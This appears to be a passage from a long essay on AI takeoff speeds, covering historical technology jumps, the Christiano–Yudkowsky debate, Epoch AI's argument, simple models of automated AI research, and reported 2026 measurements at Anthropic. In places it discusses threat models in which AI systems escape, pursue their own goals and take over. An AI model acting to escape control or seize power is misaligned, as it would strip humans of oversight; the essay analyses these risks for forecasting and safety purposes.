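They picked 21 areas of technology, from bridges to cotton gins, and collected data on 38 trends. For each new data point, they calculated how many years ahead of the old trend it was. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, a new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything larger large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from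 it.

| | Number found |
|---|---|
| Jumps of at least 10 years | 88, in 20 of the 38 trends |
| Jumps of at least 100 years | 39, in 15 trends |
| Jumps of at least 100 years that were also robust | 14, in 12 trends |
| Separate events behind those 14 | 10 |

At least one large, robust jump occurred in 32% of the trends. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so the figure is a loose upper limit for technologies in general. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, warns that much of the data is unreliable, though she would be surprised if better work added or removed more than three of the ten events.

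The ten are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Most of these are unimpressive precedents for a radical shift. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month.

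Of the ten, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place only nuclear weapons on their scale, at its lowest level. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful, though they weren't clearly a cheaper way to destroy things.

Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. American cotton production grew just as fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin as after it, and penicillin caused no sudden drop in deaths from syphilis. After the printing press, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43, which is a change of pace more than a jump. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years' progress. Grace found that jumps were most common in features of individual products, such as the size of ships.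 The study included too few trends about society as a whole, which matter most here, to show much about them.

Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 12 (24%) had a big discontinuity. He guessed that about a third of those, or 4 of the 50 (8%), would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. He raised the estimate to 30% for AI, but admitted that he hadn't done so in a principled way.

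These numbers give the chance of a jump in the technology. The chance that a jump leads straight to RTAI should be much lower, because most jumps are too small or too narrow to transform society. But a sudden effect doesn't need a jump in the underlying technology. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year after year without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could make it across without stopping. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, a single flight raised the record speed to about four times that of the fastest liners. This could have been predicted from the trend in aeroplanes' range, but not from earlier Atlantic records.

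A commenter on Sempere's post raised a similar objection to the whole exercise, arguing that experts can nearly always find some measure that rose smoothly, though other people may have had no idea it was rising. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. European shipbuilders had improved their ships over generations, but the Aztecs encountered the improved ships all at once and were conquered long before industrial growth.

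## The argument that weaker systems will change the economy first

Christiano expects AI to develop much as European ships did, with most of the earlier, worse versions being useful to somebody. In his post *arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he argues that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. He adds in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that people will have strong reasons to build the weaker version and use it as soon as they can. If these claims are right, the world will already be changing very fast when the most powerful systems arrive.

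Christiano thinks this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts' count of sudden jumps offers some support, since about two thirds of the trends it examined had no large, robust jump.

The weaker AI Christiano has in mind is still very strong. In a passage that he and Yudkowsky argued over in 2021, he describes a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In the slow takeoff he expects, the weaker systems might therefore bring growth of around 30%, which is well into RTAI. To reach a conclusion about TAI, we have to extend the reasoning to say that before AI that can produce 30% growth, there should be somewhat worse AI that changes life about as much as electricity did. This extension seems fair, but any objection to the original argument also applies to it.

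### A slightly weaker system comes first

In a section-by-section response to *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky mostly granted that weaker versions come first, but he argued that a close precursor can be much less capable. An AI with 19 of the 20 insights a later system needs doesn't have 95% of that system's ability. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology, if you count everything it used, down to the routine mathematics of neural networks. It still broke the trend in how well programs played Go.

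This is one form of the missing-insight objection, which Christiano calls the search for a "secret sauce". He replied that technologies haven't commonly depended on one, that AI applications so far had relied relatively little on key insights, and that he saw no reason for powerful AI to be different. Yudkowsky answered with a list of counterexamples: fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, the transformer (the neural network design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He also complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default without naming the technologies that supposedly showed it.

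Christiano's better answer was that it is easier to leap ahead in a field where nobody has spent much money, as DeepMind could in Go. He expected companies to have put trillions of dollars into AI research by the time the most powerful systems were close, leaving few easy improvements for one team to find. He would have tested this on Go by plotting playing strength against research spending, though he admitted that he didn't know Go's history in much detail.

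Spending has since moved a long way in the direction he predicted, which makes it less likely that a small group will overtake everyone with a single idea. But a company that already spends heavily could still find such an idea and keep it secret.

### The weaker system is already valuable

Most of the disagreement is about this premise. Yudkowsky thinks many abilities have thresholds below which a system is of little use. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the leader in both markets tends to take most of the business. A small advantage can therefore bring enormous returns even if the inferior product works quite well.

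His comparison of chimpanzees and humans is harder to answer. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls the "brain tech" of humans, but far less than 10% of their impact. Christiano considers this the best argument on the other side. If slightly weaker AI were like a chimpanzee, it wouldn't be very useful, and a fast takeoff would be likely.

Christiano doesn't think the weaker AI that precedes radically transformative AI would be like a chimpanzee. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, and never favoured them for being good at science, even if that would have helped their descendants in the long run. Human groups became able to outcompete chimpanzee groups almost by fluke, as a side effect of traits that helped individuals. AI developers, by contrast, select directly for usefulness. Christiano thought the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would be so capable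 that, in 2018, it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought this explained only why evolution took the route it did. A fairly small number of genetic changes still turned an animal adapted to chimpanzee life into one that could eventually build nuclear power stations. Designs like that therefore exist and small changes can produce them, so AI developers might come across one too. He allowed that modern training methods might follow a more gradual path, but he didn't think anyone should treat that as known.

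Richard Ngo, who also debated these questions with Yudkowsky, called Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures" argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A commenter on a related forum question, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, narrowed the dispute. Because humans evolved, the commenter argued, some simple changes obviously did make chimpanzee-like animals much better at accumulating culture. The remaining question is whether people deliberately looking for simple, powerful changes to their AI systems would miss them.

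Christiano replied that if the ability to learn almost anything is very valuable, designers will give up speed and low cost to get it, so it will appear early, in systems that are otherwise weak. Yudkowsky called this very plausible but argued that it proves little, because a company could put 100 times as much computing power into the new system and make it dangerous in much less than five years. Both men could therefore accept that the first truly general systems will be weak and still disagree about how long they will stay weak.

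### Thresholds in self-improvement

Yudkowsky's clearest example of a threshold is a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons sets off the next. The multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 22,000 for every one. AI that improves AI might cross a similar threshold, where a tiny change in design turns a process that dies out into one that keeps growing. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be a month, or possibly an hour.

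The same arithmetic can also support Christiano's view. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 693 generations to double, so growth just above the threshold is slow when measured in generations. It looks sudden in a nuclear pile because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. A new generation of AI has usually taken months to design, train and test, so how sudden the change would look after AI crossed the threshold depends on how far automation can shorten that time.

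Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast, so AI might then take something like a year to become twice as useful, rather than ten seconds. He thought AI would eventually make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast, and that the next doubling of speed might take another six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all of these later doublings would fit into a year. A year is slow compared with Yudkowsky's hour, but it would still leave most of the economy very little time to change in between.

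### People use the weaker system in time

Yudkowsky expects weaker AI to have little effect on the economy even where it works well, because laws and bureaucracies limit how quickly it can be used. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval and manufacturing take months. Flawless translation wouldn't open borders to workers, since most of the barriers have nothing to do with language. He also expects the best prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore these obstacles kills everyone within seconds.

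Christiano replies by again appealing to the middle of the range. Current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so some AI in between should take an intermediate length of time. He also argues that if somebody can raise enough money to train AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train AI that could merely transform the world, since the owners would get six months of enormous profits. Yudkowsky thought somebody might make money this way, perhaps by selling superhuman translation, without coming close to doubling the world economy.

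Six months of high profits would barely count as a precursor period. Investors would notice, but most firms couldn't reorganise their work in that time, and life would not have changed as it did with electricity. So Christiano's argument from profit is good evidence that someone will sell the weaker system, but not that society will have absorbed it before a stronger one arrives.

He also conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. The same should apply to the rest of the economy. The longer law or caution holds back useful systems, the more the economy will change at once when the restrictions end.

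Christiano's argument therefore makes it likely that AI of intermediate *capability* will exist, but less certain that it will have an intermediate *impact*. He never treated the conclusion as certain, and in 2022 he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. Ngo noted that even Christiano's gradual version is faster than any mainstream view, and thought that settling the dispute would make little difference to AI safety work.

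Experience since 2021 has favoured Christiano in one respect, because AI systems well short of the most powerful kind have been around for years and have been worth paying for. In 2021 he said that OpenAI's coding model, Codex, was still not useful, and predicted that a series of slightly better coding assistants would speed up programming very significantly before anything more drastic happened. By late 2025, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace messaging app. Yudkowsky had said that weaker systems like these might exist, so their existence hardly refutes him.

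### Epoch AI's case for broad automation first

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued from economic data that AI will take over a large share of conventional jobs before it can fully take over research and development (R&D). They expect any great acceleration in science and technology to come later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published their argument as *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

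The argument begins with how much research contributes to growth. Output per unit of labour in the United States has grown by around 1.9% a year since 1988. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett add about the same again for public R&D, based on work by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens. R&D therefore accounts for roughly 0.4 points, or about 20% of the total. Around half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment and buildings to use. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D, so ordinary work is the bigger market for AI.

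The 20% figure probably understates research's contribution, because better technology is one reason firms buy more equipment. In the standard growth model, with the weight of 0.6 that Erdil and Barnett give to labour, each point of technological progress raises labour productivity by 1/0.6, or about 1.67 points, once investment has caught up. Research would then explain about 0.67 of the 1.9 points, or 35%. This is still a minority, so the correction does not change their ranking.

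A bigger difficulty is that the figure describes where growth came from when all researchers were human, which doesn't show which jobs AI will be able to do first. The most valuable use of AI needn't be the earliest. Erdil and Barnett themselves accept that a technology that only automated R&D, but did so fully, would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

Erdil and Barnett base their argument about which systems will change the economy first on the tasks that researchers do. They took a list of 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, an American occupational survey, and judged that AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone, using just language, logic or mathematics. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which also included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model,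 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations, and found that much of the work requires physical presence or complicated use of computers. They argue that before an AI could do all of this well, it would already be able to do a great many routine jobs.

They conclude that takeoff will be "diffuse and salient". Diffuse means that automation will spread across a large part of the economy instead of staying mostly within research. Salient means that most people will notice it, for example because many workers lose their jobs. Explosive growth would follow a precursor period of several years or even decades, with several disruptive waves of automation.

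Tamay Besiroglu, who ran Epoch AI with Erdil, made a similar point in *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Besiroglu compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the industrial revolution a horsepower explosion. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed along with the supply of power, and he expects AI to transform the economy through a similar mixture of changes.

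### AI research as a possible exception

Medical science suits Erdil and Barnett's argument because so much of it happens at a laboratory bench. AI research happens mostly on computers, so a system that could write code, run experiments and interpret the results might do most of an AI researcher's job without doing any physical work.

The point about physical work can even reverse the order. Retail work is one of their examples of a common job, and shop workers have to stock shelves. If AI's lack of hands keeps it from replacing medical scientists, it also keeps it from replacing shop workers, but not AI researchers. AI could then automate the research that improves AI while a large part of the ordinary economy still needed people.

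Christiano also thinks AI research is unusually exposed to automation. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that machine learning resembles mathematics, where AI had recently made enormous progress. He called it "messier" and more dependent on computing power, but it also gets far more attention and investment because the leading companies badly want to automate it. Erdil and Barnett had discussed this possibility in 2025 and thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably keep AI from speeding up its own development for long.

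Their supporting evidence has weakened. They wrote that programming tools and laboratory equipment had already automated significant parts of research without any dramatic acceleration. In 2026 METR, an independent group that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez, METR estimated that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that share, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

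This finding doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, because it shows partial automation at one company and their claim was about *full* automation. AI has also been getting better at ordinary work. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports a test that Christiano cited, in which AI systems attempt freelance jobs of about ten hours each. The share they completed acceptably rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. That fits the prediction of broad automation, though the test measures what AI can do, not how many employers use it for such work.

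Patel holds two views that are unlikely to both be true if Erdil and Barnett's argument is right. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, with AI improving AI. He also says that current models can't simply take over white-collar work because they lack basic learning abilities. If he is right about both, AI might improve rapidly before it becomes a good general employee.

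Erdil has become less sure about the order too. Patel introduced the 2025 interview by saying that neither Erdil nor Besiroglu thought an intelligence explosion was plausible. But in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that one would happen within three years, through AI improving itself on a fixed stock of computers. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which leaves plenty of time for broad automation to come first, as he originally forecast. But even a 10% chance of an explosion within three years is a considerable chance that broad automation won't have time to come first.

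### Christiano's warning in November 2026

In a public lecture in Toronto that month, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that people who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He did not base the warning on a quantitative model. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hoped the real chance was much lower, but considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

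Days later, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance that AI much better than humans at almost everything would exist within a year if developers didn't slow down. Infobae reported that in September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three. Over the same two months, his probability that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two thirds, based on data he had little confidence in.

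The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano's reasons. AI had done far better at research in mathematics and computer science than he expected, and METR's findings at Anthropic pointed the same way. He said the most obvious mistake in his past forecasts was expecting slower progress.

A high risk of takeover within three years is compatible with either order, so we have to infer from his other numbers whether he still expects weaker AI to transform the economy first. The one in three chance of superintelligence within a year fits badly with his 2018 picture, in which weaker AI had already radically transformed the world before powerful AI arrived. World growth is still ordinary, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027, weaker systems would have had only a few months to transform the economy. His output test could still be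 met, because output might take four years to double after superintelligence existed and only later double within one. But the smaller economic change would then come after the most powerful systems had arrived.

The part of his view about AI research has held up better. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to the doubling of research speed that he described in 2021, although he meant the entire field and the estimate covers only one company. He still seems to expect weaker systems to come first and to matter. According to a quote from thezvi, his main short-term worry is now the increasing automation of AI development. In that case, mathematicians and AI researchers would get a precursor period of a kind, while a finance minister watching the growth figures might see almost nothing unusual.

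## How automated AI research could skip the earlier period

An AI company could bring about a radical shift by automating its own research before AI has changed much else. The idea is older than any such company. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The usual version today has four steps:

1. A company's AI systems take over more and more of the research that improves AI, until they do nearly all of it.
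2. Each improvement gives the company better AI researchers, or more of them, so capability rises faster and faster.
3. The company keeps its best systems for this work, and people outside see only older and weaker ones.
4. The company releases the results, or the systems escape, and the effects on society arrive all at once.

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automated AI research for company researchers, officials and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that it is possible. Research might accelerate enormously in secret, "with few visible effects until the resulting AI systems begin operating externally".

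The best-known description of this route is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional company called OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. It keeps its strongest models for its own research, and the public learns of its progress from a leak. The scenario still includes a short precursor period, in which OpenBrain starts selling a cheaper model in the summer and office work is in upheaval some months before superintelligence arrives.

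### How the research could feed on itself

With a fixed stock of chips, a company can use better software to run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, who then improve the software further. The research group Forethought calls this feedback loop a software intelligence explosion if it becomes runaway. Whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

In a simple model of this process, software quality is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power *r*. Doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as good if *r* is 2, but only 41% better if *r* is 0.5. Because AI systems are doing the research, their monthly effort is also assumed to be proportional to software quality.

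Doubling quality requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one. But the researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long. The table illustrates this, assuming that the first doubling takes a year, which is an invented figure.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
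|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24 months | 1,023 years |

When *r* is above 1, the model eventually breaks down. At *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 41 months, so some limit on how good software can get must stop the process before then.

The starting speed matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, the company would get its thousandfold improvement in ten months even at *r* = 1, where progress never accelerates. So if *r* is above 1, progress will speed up, but we also need to know the starting speed to judge whether the rest of society will have time to react.

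Nobody has measured *r* well. Epoch AI estimated how quickly ideas get harder to find in several areas of software, and concluded that a runaway process (*r* above 1) was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only thing that mattered. In 2025 Davidson, by then at Forethought, and his colleague Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top 0.61 times as long. They thought there was about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

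### The limit set by computing power

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and large experiments need a lot of chips. If the company's stock of chips is fixed, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work like ingredients in a recipe, where extra flour is useless without extra eggs. At 1, enough of either input can make up for any shortage of the other. Between zero and 1, adding researchers keeps helping, but the scarce input sets a ceiling on the total gain.

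The standard formula for research output with equal weights on researchers (*L*) and computing power (*K*), both starting at 1, is

output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as the company adds researchers. Output therefore approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). For σ = 0.7 the ceiling is about 5, so unlimited researchers would make research only about five times as productive.

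| Elasticity | Output with ten times as many researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No ceiling |

The last column varies enormously, while the middle one hardly changes. A company whose AI systems do the work of ten times its staff would see a fairly similar speed-up at any of these values, so early evidence is unlikely to settle the argument.

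The figure of 0.7 comes from work by the economists Oberfield and Raval on labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI uses it as a stand-in because it knows of no good estimate for AI research. With that elasticity, it expects a software-only explosion to stall before efficiency has improved tenfold. It also notes that, of the fields it studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest software progress, each at around three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well researchers could do with fewer of them. Epoch AI accepts that the elasticity in AI research might be 1 or more, in which case this formula would not rule out an explosion.

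Others assume quite different elasticities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a model with an elasticity of exactly 1. At the other extreme, Kwa, a researcher at METR, has considered the case where part of the work is a strict bottleneck. A commenter on his post gave the example of programmers who spend half their time on things other than code. Even if AI makes the coding instant, they can at most double their output. The example involves two kinds of work, but the same reasoning applies to researchers and chips.

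The ceiling limits the pace of research but not how far it can eventually go. Research at five times the normal rate still does five years' work in one, though without the growth in computing power that those five years would normally bring. To go faster, the company would have to get more chips. According to Epoch AI, AI could speed up the supply of chips only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably among that industry's suppliers too. So if computing power is a hard limit, the feedback loop has to include a good part of the ordinary economy, and something like a precursor period becomes much more likely.

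### What AI companies have automated so far

At the CSET workshop, people from the leading companies described AI doing mostly engineering, such as writing code and fixing bugs. Humans still mostly chose the hypotheses and decided which experiments should get computing power. One well-known machine learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of another company, or perhaps the same one, was using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, so these anecdotes shouldn't be treated as typical.

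The participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of what would happen next. Toner and colleagues sort these into four:

- **Explosion:** AI automates a growing share of research, and productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold.
- **Fizzle:** automation goes just as far, but each improvement is harder to get than the last and capability levels off early.
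- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks enormously, and the tasks it can't do hold back the rest. The name comes from a rule in computer science about speeding up only part of a system.
- **Expanding pie:** people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they stay central even if research becomes very fast.

The first corresponds to a high *r*, the second to a low *r*, and the third to a low elasticity. The simple model cannot represent the fourth because it assumes that research tasks stay the same.

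Evidence of rapid automation needn't change anyone's mind. People who expect an explosion will see each automated task as a step towards automating the rest. Those who expect a plateau will reply that companies are automating the tasks that are easy to specify and check, and may soon hit a bottleneck when they reach the ones that aren't.

The share of automated work has grown since then. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic estimated its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or worked closely with people on more than 90% of the work. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on the company's busiest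 internal platform. The estimate comes from a prototype index that Anthropic builds from its own records, including messages between staff.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Counting automated tasks doesn't show whether AI is improving faster. METR tried to measure that directly, and its assessment found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it.

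METR put little weight on that last number, which came from quick Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also gave reasons to doubt the index. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Progress could also be faster than the estimate if AI takes over more research tasks.

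In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would hold back further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or computing power for experiments. Of METR's findings, this one bears most directly on the elasticity dispute, but it is also one of the least certain. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it said it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

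A doubling would also be expected under very different elasticities. Cotra works backwards from it to estimate how much faster the researchers must be. Capability grows through bigger training runs and better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for algorithmic progress. Her model gives labour and experiments equal importance, so she squares those numbers to get a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

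With an elasticity of 0.7, labour would have to speed up about 5 to 26 times to produce the same two- to threefold gain. A tripling would also be more than halfway to the ceiling of 5. So METR's result is consistent both with Anthropic's research being about to accelerate rapidly and with it being about to run short of chips. Cotra is right that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, but we can't infer from this how much further they can speed up.

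The assessment gives stronger support to the third step, about secrecy. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, accounted for much of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that somebody looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one step up and no lasting change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. The public models were only months behind the company's own, but that was enough to hide the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had attended the CSET workshop, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

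### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

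On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about a single model, not about where the research is heading.

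Waiting for observed results would have meant waiting until the research was finished, because better scores appear only afterwards. Anthropic had already experienced this problem. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

How close the company was to the threshold in the summer is disputed. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the risk report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards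 thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements.

METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One reason was that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automated all of it.

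The determination in November is only Anthropic's forecast, although the company knows more about its own future than anyone else. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the secrecy in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to achieve it.

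Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days. In the simple model, a fixed wait keeps the doublings from getting shorter indefinitely. If each doubling needed a new model, ten doublings would take at least 140 days under Anthropic's rule and at least 600 to 900 days under the longer one. The longer wait would give other people a reasonable chance to see what was happening, if every leading company followed the rule.

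### The revised forecasts

The AI 2027 team has changed its views several times this year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the measures that could be checked was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the team later raised to around 75%. At 65%, the scenario's year-long takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or somewhat longer if growth in chips and staff slowed.

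*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Part of the change was a judgement call. Kokotajlo had thought such a system would need to manage tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because a new model had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers, and the forecasters' dates hardly moved.

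METR's assessment then led them to forecast much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had pictured it doing five months later. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029.

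The same group found that general progress was behind its scenario in July and that the acceleration of research was ahead of it in November. Both can be true if AI is improving faster at AI research than at most other things, as a radical shift would require. But the November forecast relies heavily on one assessment of one company, and the group published it quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

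### From automated research to a changed society

If these forecasts are right and a company fully automates its AI research in 2027, the first three steps would have happened within about two years, and few industries could reorganise around AI in that time. Epoch AI expects AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. That expectation would have been wrong about AI research, the kind that matters most here.

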